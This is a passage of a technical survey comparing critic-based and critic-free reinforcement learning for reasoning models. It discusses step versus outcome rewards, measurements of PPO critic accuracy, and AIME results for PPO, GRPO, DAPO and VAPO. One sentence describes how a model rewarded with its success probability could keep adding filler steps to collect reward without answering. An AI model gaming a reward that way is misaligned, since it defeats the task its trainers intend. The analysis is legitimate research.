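In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) made the early experimental case for step labels. They collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. In most of the data, labellers stopped at the first mistake. The team trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many candidate solutions. The step-trained model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for majority voting.

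The two large models had different training data, so the team repeated the comparison with small models trained on the same solutions. This time the large step-trained model supplied the step labels, and small models trained on them did better than those trained on final-answer labels at every amount of data. The team attributes this to credit assignment, because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed adds little information.

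The experiment tested how well each reward model ranked finished solutions from a fixed model. It didn't use either reward model to train a policy, so the result shows that a reward model trained on step labels ranks solutions better, but not that a policy needs step labels to learn. Uesato and colleagues had earlier compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school problems and found similar final-answer error rates. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to their much larger number of step labels.

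### When the total score is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcomes can be nearly as useful as step scores. In their setting every step has a hidden score and the outcome is the sum, as in an exam where students see only their total mark. The learner has $N$ responses from an old policy and wants to find a better one. It proceeds in three stages:

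- It uses half the data to fit a function that scores single steps, so that the scores add up to the observed totals as closely as possible.
- It uses this function to fill in the missing step scores in the other half.
- It runs any learning algorithm that expects step scores.

For a new policy π, the error in the predicted average total is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

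where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate scoring functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage number $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach some situation and take some action there. If the new policy depends on moves that the old data rarely contain, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

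Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. The old policy picks doors at random and the new one always goes left. The new policy uses each left door twice as often as the old one, so $C$ is 2, but it follows the all-left route $2^{20}$ times as often, or about a million. A simple analysis of outcome data would have to use this larger number instead of $C$.

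The fitted function might score early steps too high and late steps too low, so that the errors cancel. It would then match every total in the data but could still give wrong totals for a new policy. The rooms prevent this because many routes meet in each one. If the error on the way into a room varied from route to route, no single continuation could cancel all the variations, and some totals would come out wrong. So when the fit is good, the error accumulated on the way into a frequently visited room must be nearly the same for every route. Rooms where this fails must be rare under the old policy, and they are at most $C$ times as common under the new one.

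In text, two different openings never lead to the same state, because each state contains everything written so far. When discussing training on preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every step at the token level amounts to covering every complete response. Even the small update considered earlier, 0.1% on each of 10,000 tokens, raises $C$ to about 22,000 or more. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee can weaken exponentially with response length. The theorem would be more useful for reasoning if differently worded arguments with the same content counted as one state.

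Even with good coverage, a polynomial factor can be expensive. The error grows as $H^{3/2}$, so keeping the guarantee fixed requires $N$ to grow as $H^3$. Ten times as many steps then require a thousand times as many responses, and going from 20 steps to 10,000 multiplies the number by 125 million. This is an upper bound, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether better analysis could remove these factors. (The earlier variance bound, which grows only in proportion to $H$, concerns the noise in one update and not the recovery of step scores.)

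*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that collects its own data, as reasoning models do in training. With good coverage, its guarantee is only about a factor of $H$ worse than that of a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

They also construct a two-step problem where outcomes are nearly useless. The reward depends on $d$ hidden parameters. A learner given both step rewards needs a number of attempts that grows as $d^2$, while one given only their sum needs exponentially many in $d$. So even a short task can have an uninformative outcome if its reward is complicated enough.

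### When later steps drown out an early one

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, treats factory lines and chains of reasoning as the same problem, in which an inspector sees only the finished product and wants to know which stage went wrong. The theorem compares two cases that differ only at step $t$, which is valid in one and mistaken in the other. The reasoning moves through abstract states, such as "on track" and "off track", and each state depends only on the one before. Every later step blurs the difference between the two cases and preserves at most a share η of it. Telling them apart with total error ε then requires at least

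$$N \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

final outcomes, where $\Delta^2$ measures how much the cases differ right after step $t$. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. With η = 0.9 and $\Delta^2$ = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is 32. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven steps even in the better case.

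These values of η are illustrative. Emadi confirmed the decay on synthetic chains built with a chosen η but did not measure η in a language model's reasoning.

The bound is also a less serious problem for outcome rewards than it seems. When the reward is 1 or 0, the two cases can differ only in their probability of success, which is what a value function measures. The steps we cannot evaluate from outcomes are therefore the ones that hardly affect the current policy's chance of success.

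If any error in a 100-step problem makes the final answer wrong, a policy that makes errors on 1% of steps succeeds about 37% of the time. An early error reduces that chance to zero, and a few dozen responses would be enough to reveal the drop. If the policy makes errors on 10% of steps, it succeeds only about once in 38,000 attempts. An early error then makes almost no difference to the reward, because a later one would nearly always have made the answer wrong anyway. A label on each step would still reveal the early error immediately. The theorem is therefore most worrying for problems that the model almost never solves.

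Emadi argues that predicting nearly the same value for every early step is the best a critic can do with the available data. Under the theorem's assumptions, these predictions would also be accurate, because the true values of early states are almost equal.

The bound also applies only to tests that use final outcomes alone, whereas a critic can use the text too. Suppose reasoning is either on or off track, has a 5% chance of switching at each step, and gives the right answer if it ends on track. With 50 steps left, being on track rather than off track raises the chance of success by only $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percentage point. Detecting that difference from outcomes alone takes tens of thousands of responses.

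If the learner can recognise the two states, however, it sees 5,000 transitions in 100 responses, enough to estimate the switching rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying through the 50 steps then gives the value difference to within about a third. Bootstrapping uses the same structure by passing values back one step at a time. But it is difficult to learn to recognise "on track" in the text without step labels.

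Emadi also argues that adding responses to a group, as in GRPO, soon stops helping because responses to the same prompt are correlated. On grade-school problems the measured correlation was about 0.49, which means 16 responses carry about as much information as two independent ones. But independent samples from one policy are uncorrelated once the prompt is fixed. The measured correlation most likely reflects the mix of easy and hard problems, and GRPO removes that difference in difficulty by comparing responses only within a prompt.

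### A claimed gap of n / log n

A verifier is a model that reads a chain of reasoning and judges whether it reaches the right answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, states that training a verifier on chains of $n$ steps takes on the order of $n/\ln n$ times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels.

The argument applies when different models can produce the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps, which is nearly always the case. Its hypothetical models succeed equally often but tend to make mistakes at different steps, so their success rates do not show where each one is weak.

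The thesis gives a ratio of about 6.7 for 20 steps and about 21.7 for 100 steps. Both numbers come from substituting the number of steps for $n$ in $n/\ln n$, although the thesis describes the 6.7 as measured in one remark. The theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies $n/\ln n$, so it shows how the ratio grows but not its value at any given length.

Guo measured a ratio of 4.8 ± 0.3 on competition mathematics with an average of 14.3 steps. The formula gives 5.4 for that length, or about 4.1 after correcting for wrong labels. The agreement is encouraging, but a measurement at one average length cannot show how the ratio grows with length.

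There is also a gap in the argument. With $N$ examples and a constant $d$ for the complexity of the models, the theorem gives these bounds on the verifier's error:

$$\text{step labels: at most } \frac{d\,n\ln(N/n)}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{outcome labels: at least } \frac{d\,n\ln N}{N}$$

Both stated bounds are proportional to $n$, so their ratio is $\ln N/\ln(N/n)$, or about 1.3 for $n = 20$ steps and $N = 10^6$ examples. The bounds therefore do not establish a gap of $n/\ln n$, which is better treated as a conjecture supported by one measurement.

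Complete worked solutions can teach a model more than marks on each step. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models that write binary tokens, that the number of examples a learner needs does not grow with the length of the chain if it is shown every intermediate token. This learner imitates solutions it is given, so the result does not carry over to a policy that has to find good reasoning for itself.

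### What a critic can and cannot add

The theorems can all hold at once because they set the learner different tasks:

| Result | What the learner has to find | Extra cost of seeing only outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A good policy, from data that cover what it will do | At most polynomial in the number of steps |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step example | A good policy when the reward has $d$ hidden parameters | Exponential in $d$ |
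| Emadi | Whether one step was valid, from final outcomes alone | Exponential in the number of steps remaining |
| Guo | A verifier for finished chains | About $n/\ln n$, if the claim is right |

A factor of $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$, so it fits within the polynomial factor that Jia and colleagues allow. Emadi says the exponential result falls outside their coverage condition, because the coverage number grows exponentially in deep chains.

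A critic trained only on outcomes adds no new information about steps, because it learns from the same responses and rewards that GRPO uses. But it can combine evidence from many responses. If the model often divides by an unknown across thousands of algebra problems, a critic may learn that this step usually lowers the chance of success, and then penalise it even in a response that still reached the correct answer.

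GRPO averages rewards separately for each prompt, but the policy still combines information across prompts, because the same parameters control division in every problem and their updates add up. A critic helps with a step like division only if it learns how that step affects the reward sooner than the policy does.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes a critique of a piece of reasoning and then predicts whether the result is right. It gives a lower bound on how much information about the steps the critique must contain. The critique must contain some if three conditions hold: the outcome is hard to guess from superficial features, the predictions are accurate, and the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome. Recoveries like the one in response 4 weaken the last condition. Because the outcome is a single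 bit, the bound can never guarantee more than one bit of information about the steps per response.

New information about individual steps has to come from beyond the final-answer rewards already collected. People or checking programs can label steps, and a trainer can give a critic the reference answer. The trainer can also sample more continuations from a partial response, which produces outcomes that bear directly on the step being evaluated.

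Jia and colleagues show that using each step's advantage as its reward turns such continuations into step rewards without changing which policy is best. In response 4 the three advantages add up to 0.5, the final reward minus the starting value, so the total still ranks responses to that problem by their outcome. They also prove that rewarding each step with the chance of success itself can favour a worse policy. For example, after noticing the lost solution, a model could keep adding filler steps and collect 0.95 for each one without ever giving the answer.

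## Measurements of whether learned critics recognise the steps that matter

A critic helps to single out good and bad steps only if its predictions change when the chance of success changes. Researchers can check this at any point in a response by having the policy finish it many times from there and counting how often the answer is right. With 256 continuations, this Monte Carlo estimate of the chance of success has a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points, which makes it a good reference for judging a critic.

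The studies that tested this found that PPO's usual critic predicts fairly well whether a response will succeed but is poor at identifying which steps matter.

### VinePPO's test of PPO's critic

*VinePPO* trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). It tuned PPO extensively, then compared PPO's critic with reference values from 256 continuations at each step of the reasoning.

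For the larger model on MATH, the critic's predictions were off by 0.11 on average. The critic often gave high values to nearly hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones. But it was still a more accurate baseline than GRPO's group mean, which was off by 0.15 when used as the prediction for every step of the response, and RLOO's baseline, which was off by 0.18.

The critic's error grew as responses went on. The team suspects that the critic can rely on memorisation early on, because openings resemble the training data, but that later steps vary too much for this to work. Estimates from a few sampled continuations became more accurate as responses went on, because the policy has little left to decide when a solution is nearly finished.

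The most damaging test checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Guessing would succeed one time in five. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly.

Explained variance, the usual check on a critic, did not reveal the failure. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score well on it by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't compare two possible next steps.

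The reference values also show that most steps have almost no advantage. In one example, the model has to find a/b given that (2 − 7i)(a + bi) is purely imaginary. The chance of success is 0.4 at the start and doesn't change after the first of the solution's five steps, an introductory remark. Once the model has multiplied out the brackets correctly in the second step, it always succeeds, so the remaining three steps have an advantage of zero.

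A critic that predicted no change at any step would be right about four of these five steps but miss the only one that matters, so low average error is weak evidence of good credit assignment. Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.4 gives +0.6 to all five steps, including the four that changed nothing. If few steps matter, accurate step-level credit can remove more noise.

### Replacing the critic with samples

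The VinePPO method drops the critic and also uses sampling during training. At the end of each reasoning step, the policy samples nine extra continuations, and the share that succeed is the estimated value at that point. The advantage of every token in a step is the change in estimated value across that step. This corresponds to the λ = 0 column for response 4, with sampled values in place of a perfect critic's. The estimates are unbiased even with one continuation per step, and extra continuations only reduce the noise.

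| Accuracy (%) | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO and PPO differed only in how they estimated values, so VinePPO's lead of 1.2 to 4.9 points measures the benefit of better value estimates. For both models, the lead was larger on the harder problems. PPO also beat GRPO in all four settings, even though PPO's critic could barely rank next steps. That fits the finding that the critic was the better baseline, but PPO also had the most thorough tuning.

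All the methods trained on 64 responses per question, but this count leaves out VinePPO's extra continuations, which supplied outcomes that PPO's critic never had. For the smaller model on MATH, accuracy rose from 19.9% with one continuation per step to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. The experiment therefore shows that accurate step values help training, but not that a critic could learn such values from the original responses.

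Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7B model and up to five times as long for the 1.1B model. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took for the 7B model and about a third for the 1.1B model. It also saved the 112 GB of memory that a 7B critic and its optimiser occupy.

These savings depend on short responses. If a response has $n$ steps and each continuation is as long as the part it replaces, nine continuations per step generate about $4.5n$ times as many tokens as the response, which is 45 times for 10 steps and 900 times for 200. The continuations can run in parallel, so the time grows more slowly than the token count. But solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems are short by current standards, and a 20,000-token response from a reasoning model would require either far more computation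 or much coarser steps.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Learned critics avoid this problem, but early attempts to use them on long responses went badly. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance study that preceded VAPO, applied PPO with its usual settings to a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, PPO scored 5.6% with a context of 8,000 tokens, while GRPO scored 35.8%.

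The team traced the collapse to two faults in the critic. One was how it was initialised, a problem VAPO later described. A critic copied from a reward model scores unfinished text too low, so its predictions rise as the text grows. The one-step surprise is therefore positive at most tokens, even where the chance of success has not changed. GAE adds up these surprises from each token onward, so the earliest tokens get the largest unwarranted advantages.

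Yuan and colleagues concluded that this favours early tokens over later ones and so shortens the responses. Bootstrapping may explain the effect, because the policy receives the real reward if it finishes, but its advantage for continuing to reason depends on the critic's low estimate for unfinished text. Stopping therefore looks better than it is.

The other fault was the decay of the reward signal, which VAPO illustrates at a distance of 100 tokens. Over longer distances, the weight $\lambda^{T-t}$ of the final reward at token $t$, in a response that ends at position $T$, all but vanishes:

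| Distance from the reward | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

At λ = 0.95 the weight on the reward halves about every 14 tokens, and at λ = 0.99 about every 69. Keeping half the weight after 10,000 tokens would require a λ of about 0.99993.

This decay also undermines the critic's training. The critic's target for each token mixes the final reward with its own predictions for later tokens. At λ = 0.95, about 95% of the weight falls on predictions for the next 60 tokens. For tokens far from the end, the target therefore contains almost no information about whether the answer was right. That information reaches them only over many rounds of training, along with any errors in the predictions.

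Yuan and colleagues made two fixes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. First, before training the policy, they froze it and trained the critic on its responses at λ = 1 until the critic's predictions stabilised. Second, during policy training, they kept λ = 1 for the critic, so that every token's target was the final reward, but used a lower λ to compute the policy's advantages.

With both repairs, accuracy rose from 5.6% to 41.9% at the 8,000-token setting. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. GRPO can probably do better than this, since DeepSeek had reported 47.0% in a comparable setting with different training data.

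The choice of λ for the policy made a large difference:

| λ for the policy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

These scores are some of the best evidence for learned credit on long responses. At λ = 0.99, a token 4,000 positions from the end receives essentially none of the final reward directly, so the policy learned its early steps almost entirely from the critic's predictions. The policy scored 12.5 points higher than when the critic served only as a baseline, and that baseline setting also scored lower than GRPO. But the scores come from one study with one model, and AIME has only 30 problems a year.

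The evidence for reward decay in the critic is weaker. The run without separate λ settings also scored 29.4% on AIME, which suggests that it used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the team did not test a pretrained critic that continued to train at λ = 0.95, and only the calculation supports this part of the diagnosis.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that the policy's advantages can use any value function without adding bias. But their algebra removes the value function only where it acts as a baseline. It remains in the bootstrapped part of the estimate, where wrong predictions bias the update, as in the example with "So" and "Thus".

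Later recipes, several of which *S3AC* (2026) lists, stabilise critics further, for example by adapting λ to response length or combining several critics.

### Telling responses apart but not steps

Training the critic at λ = 1 removes the decay, but it does not ensure that the critic's predictions track the reasoning. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PPO at λ = 1 on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They plotted the critic's predictions along right and wrong responses to the same problems. In ten randomly chosen examples, the two curves typically did not separate clearly until the last few tokens, which they call the tail effect.

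The plots alone do not prove that the critic was wrong. A correct and an incorrect response may have had the same chance of success until late on, so even an accurate critic might not separate them earlier. The advantage should also vanish once the outcome is certain. Finding real errors requires comparing the critic's predictions with the outcomes of fresh continuations, as three other studies from 2026 did.

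Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, took 64 responses and sampled between 128 and 256 continuations from each of 19 points along each response. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. The success rate of the continuations often jumped between neighbouring points while the critic's prediction barely moved or moved the wrong way. As training went on, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response, which the team calls value flattening.

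*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 continuations per point and larger training runs on Qwen3 models. It confirmed VinePPO's finding that the critic's error generally grows along the response. By the last point checked, the critic ranked text from a successful response above text from a failed one 78% of the time. But the changes it predicted were almost uncorrelated with the measured changes in analysis steps and in implementation steps, which together made up about 90% of the reasoning.

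*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate at nine points along each response and checked only whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or a fall between neighbouring points. For Qwen3-8B-Base, PPO's critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is worse than chance. In one response, the policy's chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when it wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution, but the critic predicted a rise of almost 4 points.

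Sampling noise explains some of these errors. When the true chance of success hardly changes, the measured direction of the change is random, so even a perfect critic would be right only half the time. But in a related test with a fixed policy, a standard critic was right only 51.2% of the time on changes larger than one standard error.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the flatness. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ is the average prediction over a response of $T$ tokens and $R$ is the final reward, the critic's loss splits into two parts:

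$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2 \;=\; (\bar v-R)^2 \;+\; \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The first part pulls the average prediction towards the outcome. The second penalises any variation within the response, because every token has the same target. Neighbouring tokens also have contexts that differ by a single token, so they produce nearly the same training update, which draws their predictions even closer together.

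The identity is correct, but it does not make flat predictions the best solution. Over many continuations from the same text, squared error is lowest when the critic predicts the true chance of success, even if that chance changes sharply from step to step. The penalty is harmful because training data are limited and a critic rarely sees more than one continuation of the same long text. The team also trained critics on a simulated maze, where the true values are known. With the same training settings, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

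### Keeping one prediction per prompt

SPPO addresses the tail effect with a critic that takes only the prompt as input and predicts the probability that the policy will solve it. Every token in the response gets the same advantage, the reward minus this prediction. Credit is as uniform as in GRPO, but SPPO needs only one response per prompt because its baseline doesn't come from a group of responses.

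| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks (%) | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 8 responses | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 45.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| 7B model | 52.5 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

A 1.5B critic worked as well for the 7B policy as a full-sized one, with an average of 58.6%. The team reports that SPPO matched GRPO's peak 5.9 times faster, mainly because it generated fewer responses per update.

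The critic's predictions did not have to be precise to serve as a baseline. Across 200 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between these predictions and the policy's success rates over 64 attempts per prompt. For prompts that the policy almost never solved, the critic still predicted about a 0.5 chance of success.

SPPO assigns uniform credit within a response, so it does not solve the temporal credit assignment problem, although the SPPO paper says it "effectively solves" it. The comparison with PPO also does not show that PPO's critic turned the average update in the wrong direction. At λ = 1 even a poor critic is a valid baseline, so PPO's lower scores must have another cause, such as noise or the training settings.

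The gap may also depend on the setup. In the TPPO paper's reruns on Qwen3 base models with eight responses per prompt, SPPO beat PPO by only 1.0 point at 4 billion parameters and 0.5 at 8 billion. With one response per prompt on the 8B model, the two scored almost the same.

### A failed critic and worthless credit

SPPO's result shows that training can do without the predictions of a critic that barely distinguishes between steps. It leaves open whether reasoning models would benefit from accurate step-level credit, which can only be tested with accurate values.

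VinePPO used sampled values instead of a learned critic's and improved on PPO in all four settings, so a poor critic was at least part of what limited PPO's performance on short solutions. But the test combines two benefits of sampled values. They give a less noisy baseline, and the differences between successive values give mistakes negative credit even in responses that go on to reach the correct answer. A run that used the same samples only as a baseline would separate the two.

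The defence of GRPO is weaker if step-level credit is valuable but current critics cannot supply it. GRPO's success would then reflect the weakness of those critics, and a better critic could change the comparison. If step-level credit were worthless, longer responses would give no new reason to want a critic.

### Training critics to follow the steps

The three studies that measured these failures also tested fixes for them. Their main experiments all kept λ at 1 and changed only the critic.

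Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at three points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, and at a fourth near the end of long responses. This reduced the squared error at the first three points by 36%, 11% and 21%. The points also had to be well spread, since choosing three at random gave a slightly lower score than ordinary PPO.

TPPO changes what the critic outputs. An ordinary critic predicts the value at each token afresh. TPPO's critic outputs a change at each token and adds the changes up:

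$$\hat V_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i\Big)$$

Here $c_1$ sets the starting value, each later $c_i$ is a change, and σ converts the total from log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) into a probability. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the true change in log-odds at a token as the logarithm of the ratio of that token's probability among continuations that succeed to its probability among those that fail.

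In response 4, dividing by x lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, so the odds fall from 1 to 0.25. This means the division is four times as common in failures as in successes, and the log-odds fall by 1.39. Noticing the lost solution then raises the chance of success to 0.95, which adds 4.33 to the log-odds.

The critic still learns only from final outcomes, with a cross-entropy loss in place of squared error. Computing values by adding up changes gives it no new information, since any series of values between 0 and 1 can be written this way. But an output of zero now means that nothing has changed, which makes it easier to express the values of responses in which most steps do not matter.

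With a fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. During joint training, TPPO's lead over PPO grew to 4–7 points.

Liang and colleagues' method, πPPO, gives the critic other attempts at the same prompt as extra input, labelled right or wrong, with one of each where possible. The policy does not receive them. The critic's input excludes the final outcome of the response it is evaluating, so its prediction remains a valid baseline.

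These other attempts help because the critic may not know how to solve the problem. For a fixed policy, they do not change the true chance of success from a given partial response. At the last point checked, the mean squared error fell from about 0.15 to 0.05, and the correlation with measured changes rose from near zero to about 0.2. Without the labels, most of the gain in the policy's accuracy disappeared.

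| Average mathematics accuracy (%) | GRPO | PPO | PPO with repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 39.3 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Wang and colleagues (TPPO), Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues (TPPO), Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 43.5 | 50.3 |
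| Liang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 48.3 | 47.9 | 51.6 |

Every repaired critic beat GRPO, while ordinary PPO did worse than GRPO in five of the six rows. Better critics evidently help, but it is less clear that they do so by identifying the right steps. At λ = 1, even a perfect critic gives positive credit to a mistake if the response still reaches the right answer. TPPO's critic gets the direction of change wrong almost half the time, so step-level credit is unlikely to explain TPPO's seven-point gain. The gain more likely comes from a more accurate baseline, and the TPPO team did find smaller errors in its critic's values at every position they tested.

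The team also reports that, over the last four checkpoints, the signs of TPPO's advantages matched the sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. This is little evidence that the critic recognises which steps matter, because at λ = 1 the advantage is the reward minus a value between 0 and 1, so the reward alone normally determines its sign. The main exception is when the reference advantage is exactly zero, which happens when all the continuations have the same outcome as the original response.

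Such settled cases were more common with PPO's policy. At the last checkpoint, the measured success rate changed in 48.6% of PPO's intervals and 67.6% of TPPO's, a gap of 19.0 points. The gap in sign agreement was 19.4 points, and the two gaps were also close to each other at the earlier checkpoints. Sign agreement therefore mostly reflects how many outcomes each policy left undecided.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare because training data and settings can make more difference than repairing the critic, as they did in two studies of Qwen3-8B-Base. Li and colleagues and the TPPO team share several members and used nearly the same benchmarks, on which the model scored about 23% before training in both studies. Ordinary PPO then reached 48.5% in Li and colleagues' study and 37.5% in the TPPO study. The 48.5%, reached with an unrepaired critic, was also higher than TPPO's score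 with a repaired one.

Other researchers have moved further from the standard design. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) attributes noisy credit to critics that must produce a value in one step, so it has the critic write out its reasoning first. *Hista and Numca* (2026) introduces two estimators that predicted the values of partial responses more accurately than PPO or GRPO did. Adding Hista to DAPO improved the accuracy of base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but adding it to GSPO, which treats the whole response as one unit, did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

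## Training comparisons with and without a critic on mathematics and puzzles

Since 2025, several teams have trained the same model with and without a critic. Training with a critic gave better results in some of these comparisons, similar results in others and worse results in a few. Much of the variation comes from λ, from how the critic makes its predictions, and from changes to training that are unrelated to credit assignment.

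### DeepSeek's test of PPO against GRPO

DeepSeek published its own comparison when explaining why it used GRPO for R1. It trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on MATH with both PPO and GRPO. The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but nearly matched it at λ = 1.

The failure at λ = 0.95 is weak evidence against critics, because at that setting the policy learned almost entirely from the critic's predictions, however bad they were. At λ = 1 the critic supplies only a baseline, and the better result there suggests that a learned baseline was about as useful as the group mean. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that DeepSeek reported only these two settings, and a coarse search can easily miss a narrow range of good values just below 1.

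PPO at λ = 1 has done better elsewhere. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO achieved much higher accuracy and reward than GRPO in Logic-RL, a project that trained models on logic puzzles. GRPO also did worse than REINFORCE++, which has no critic either, so the lack of a critic cannot fully explain GRPO's weaker results.

### Six runs from one base model

Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, is the nearest thing to a shared test bed. Several teams applied reinforcement learning to it directly, without first showing it worked examples, and reported its accuracy on AIME 2024:

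| Training run on Qwen2.5-32B | Critic | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO at λ = 0.95, VAPO team | Yes | 5 |
| GRPO, DAPO team | No | 30 |
| GRPO, DeepSeek | No | 47 |
| PPO at λ = 1, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Yes | 48 |
| DAPO | No | 50 |
| VAPO | Yes | 60 |

The two GRPO runs differ by 17 points and the two plain PPO runs by 43, so data and settings evidently matter at least as much as having a critic.

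The PPO run at 48% comes from *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University. The project deliberately used a simple recipe, with λ = 1 and a reward of 1 or 0. Its run slightly beat DeepSeek's GRPO run in a tenth of the training steps, but the two were trained on different problems. In the team's own evaluation, the released DAPO model scored 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 37.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 48.1% and 36.0% for the PPO model.

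On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the PPO model scored 55.5% and the DAPO model scored 16.0%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and the DAPO team had trained its model only on problems with whole-number answers, so the model's low score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its reasoning.

Hu and colleagues credit the critic with keeping training stable. They found that it gave lower values to repetitive text, whereas GRPO gives a correct response full reward even if part of it is stuck in a loop. They claim that this eventually makes GRPO collapse, citing discussions among other users. DeepSeek's and DAPO's runs show that collapse is not inevitable.

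### How much of VAPO's lead comes from its critic?

DAPO and VAPO are the best-matched pair in the table because ByteDance's Seed team worked on both. Both runs sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts per round, then updated the policy on 512 responses at a time.

*DAPO* (2025) started from the GRPO run that scored 30% and added five changes in turn:

| Change to GRPO | AIME 2024 after adding it (%) |
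|---|---|
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Allow larger increases in a token's probability | 38 |
| Penalise responses that come close to the limit | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally, whatever the length of their response | 42 |
| Replace groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong | 50 |

These changes added 20 points with responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while every token in a response still received the same advantage. Poor results from plain GRPO on long responses therefore don't by themselves show that uniform credit is at fault.

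*VAPO* kept three of DAPO's ingredients: the larger probability increases, the equal token weights and the groups of 16. It added a critic with the two repairs from VC-PPO, which pretrain the critic and use separate λ settings for critic and policy. It also introduced length-adaptive GAE, which sets the policy's λ from the length $L$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, roughly the number of later tokens that count towards an advantage. The formula sets this number to $\alpha L$, a fixed share of the response length $L$. VAPO used α = 0.05, so λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000.

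The final reward's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of response length. At VAPO's setting of α = 0.05, that is two parts in a billion. Length-adaptive GAE carries the final reward further back in long responses, but the training signal for early tokens still comes almost entirely from the critic at this setting.

VAPO scored 60.4% and matched DAPO's 50% in 60% of DAPO's steps. Three repeated runs all peaked at 60% or 61%. The team also removed each of seven components in turn:

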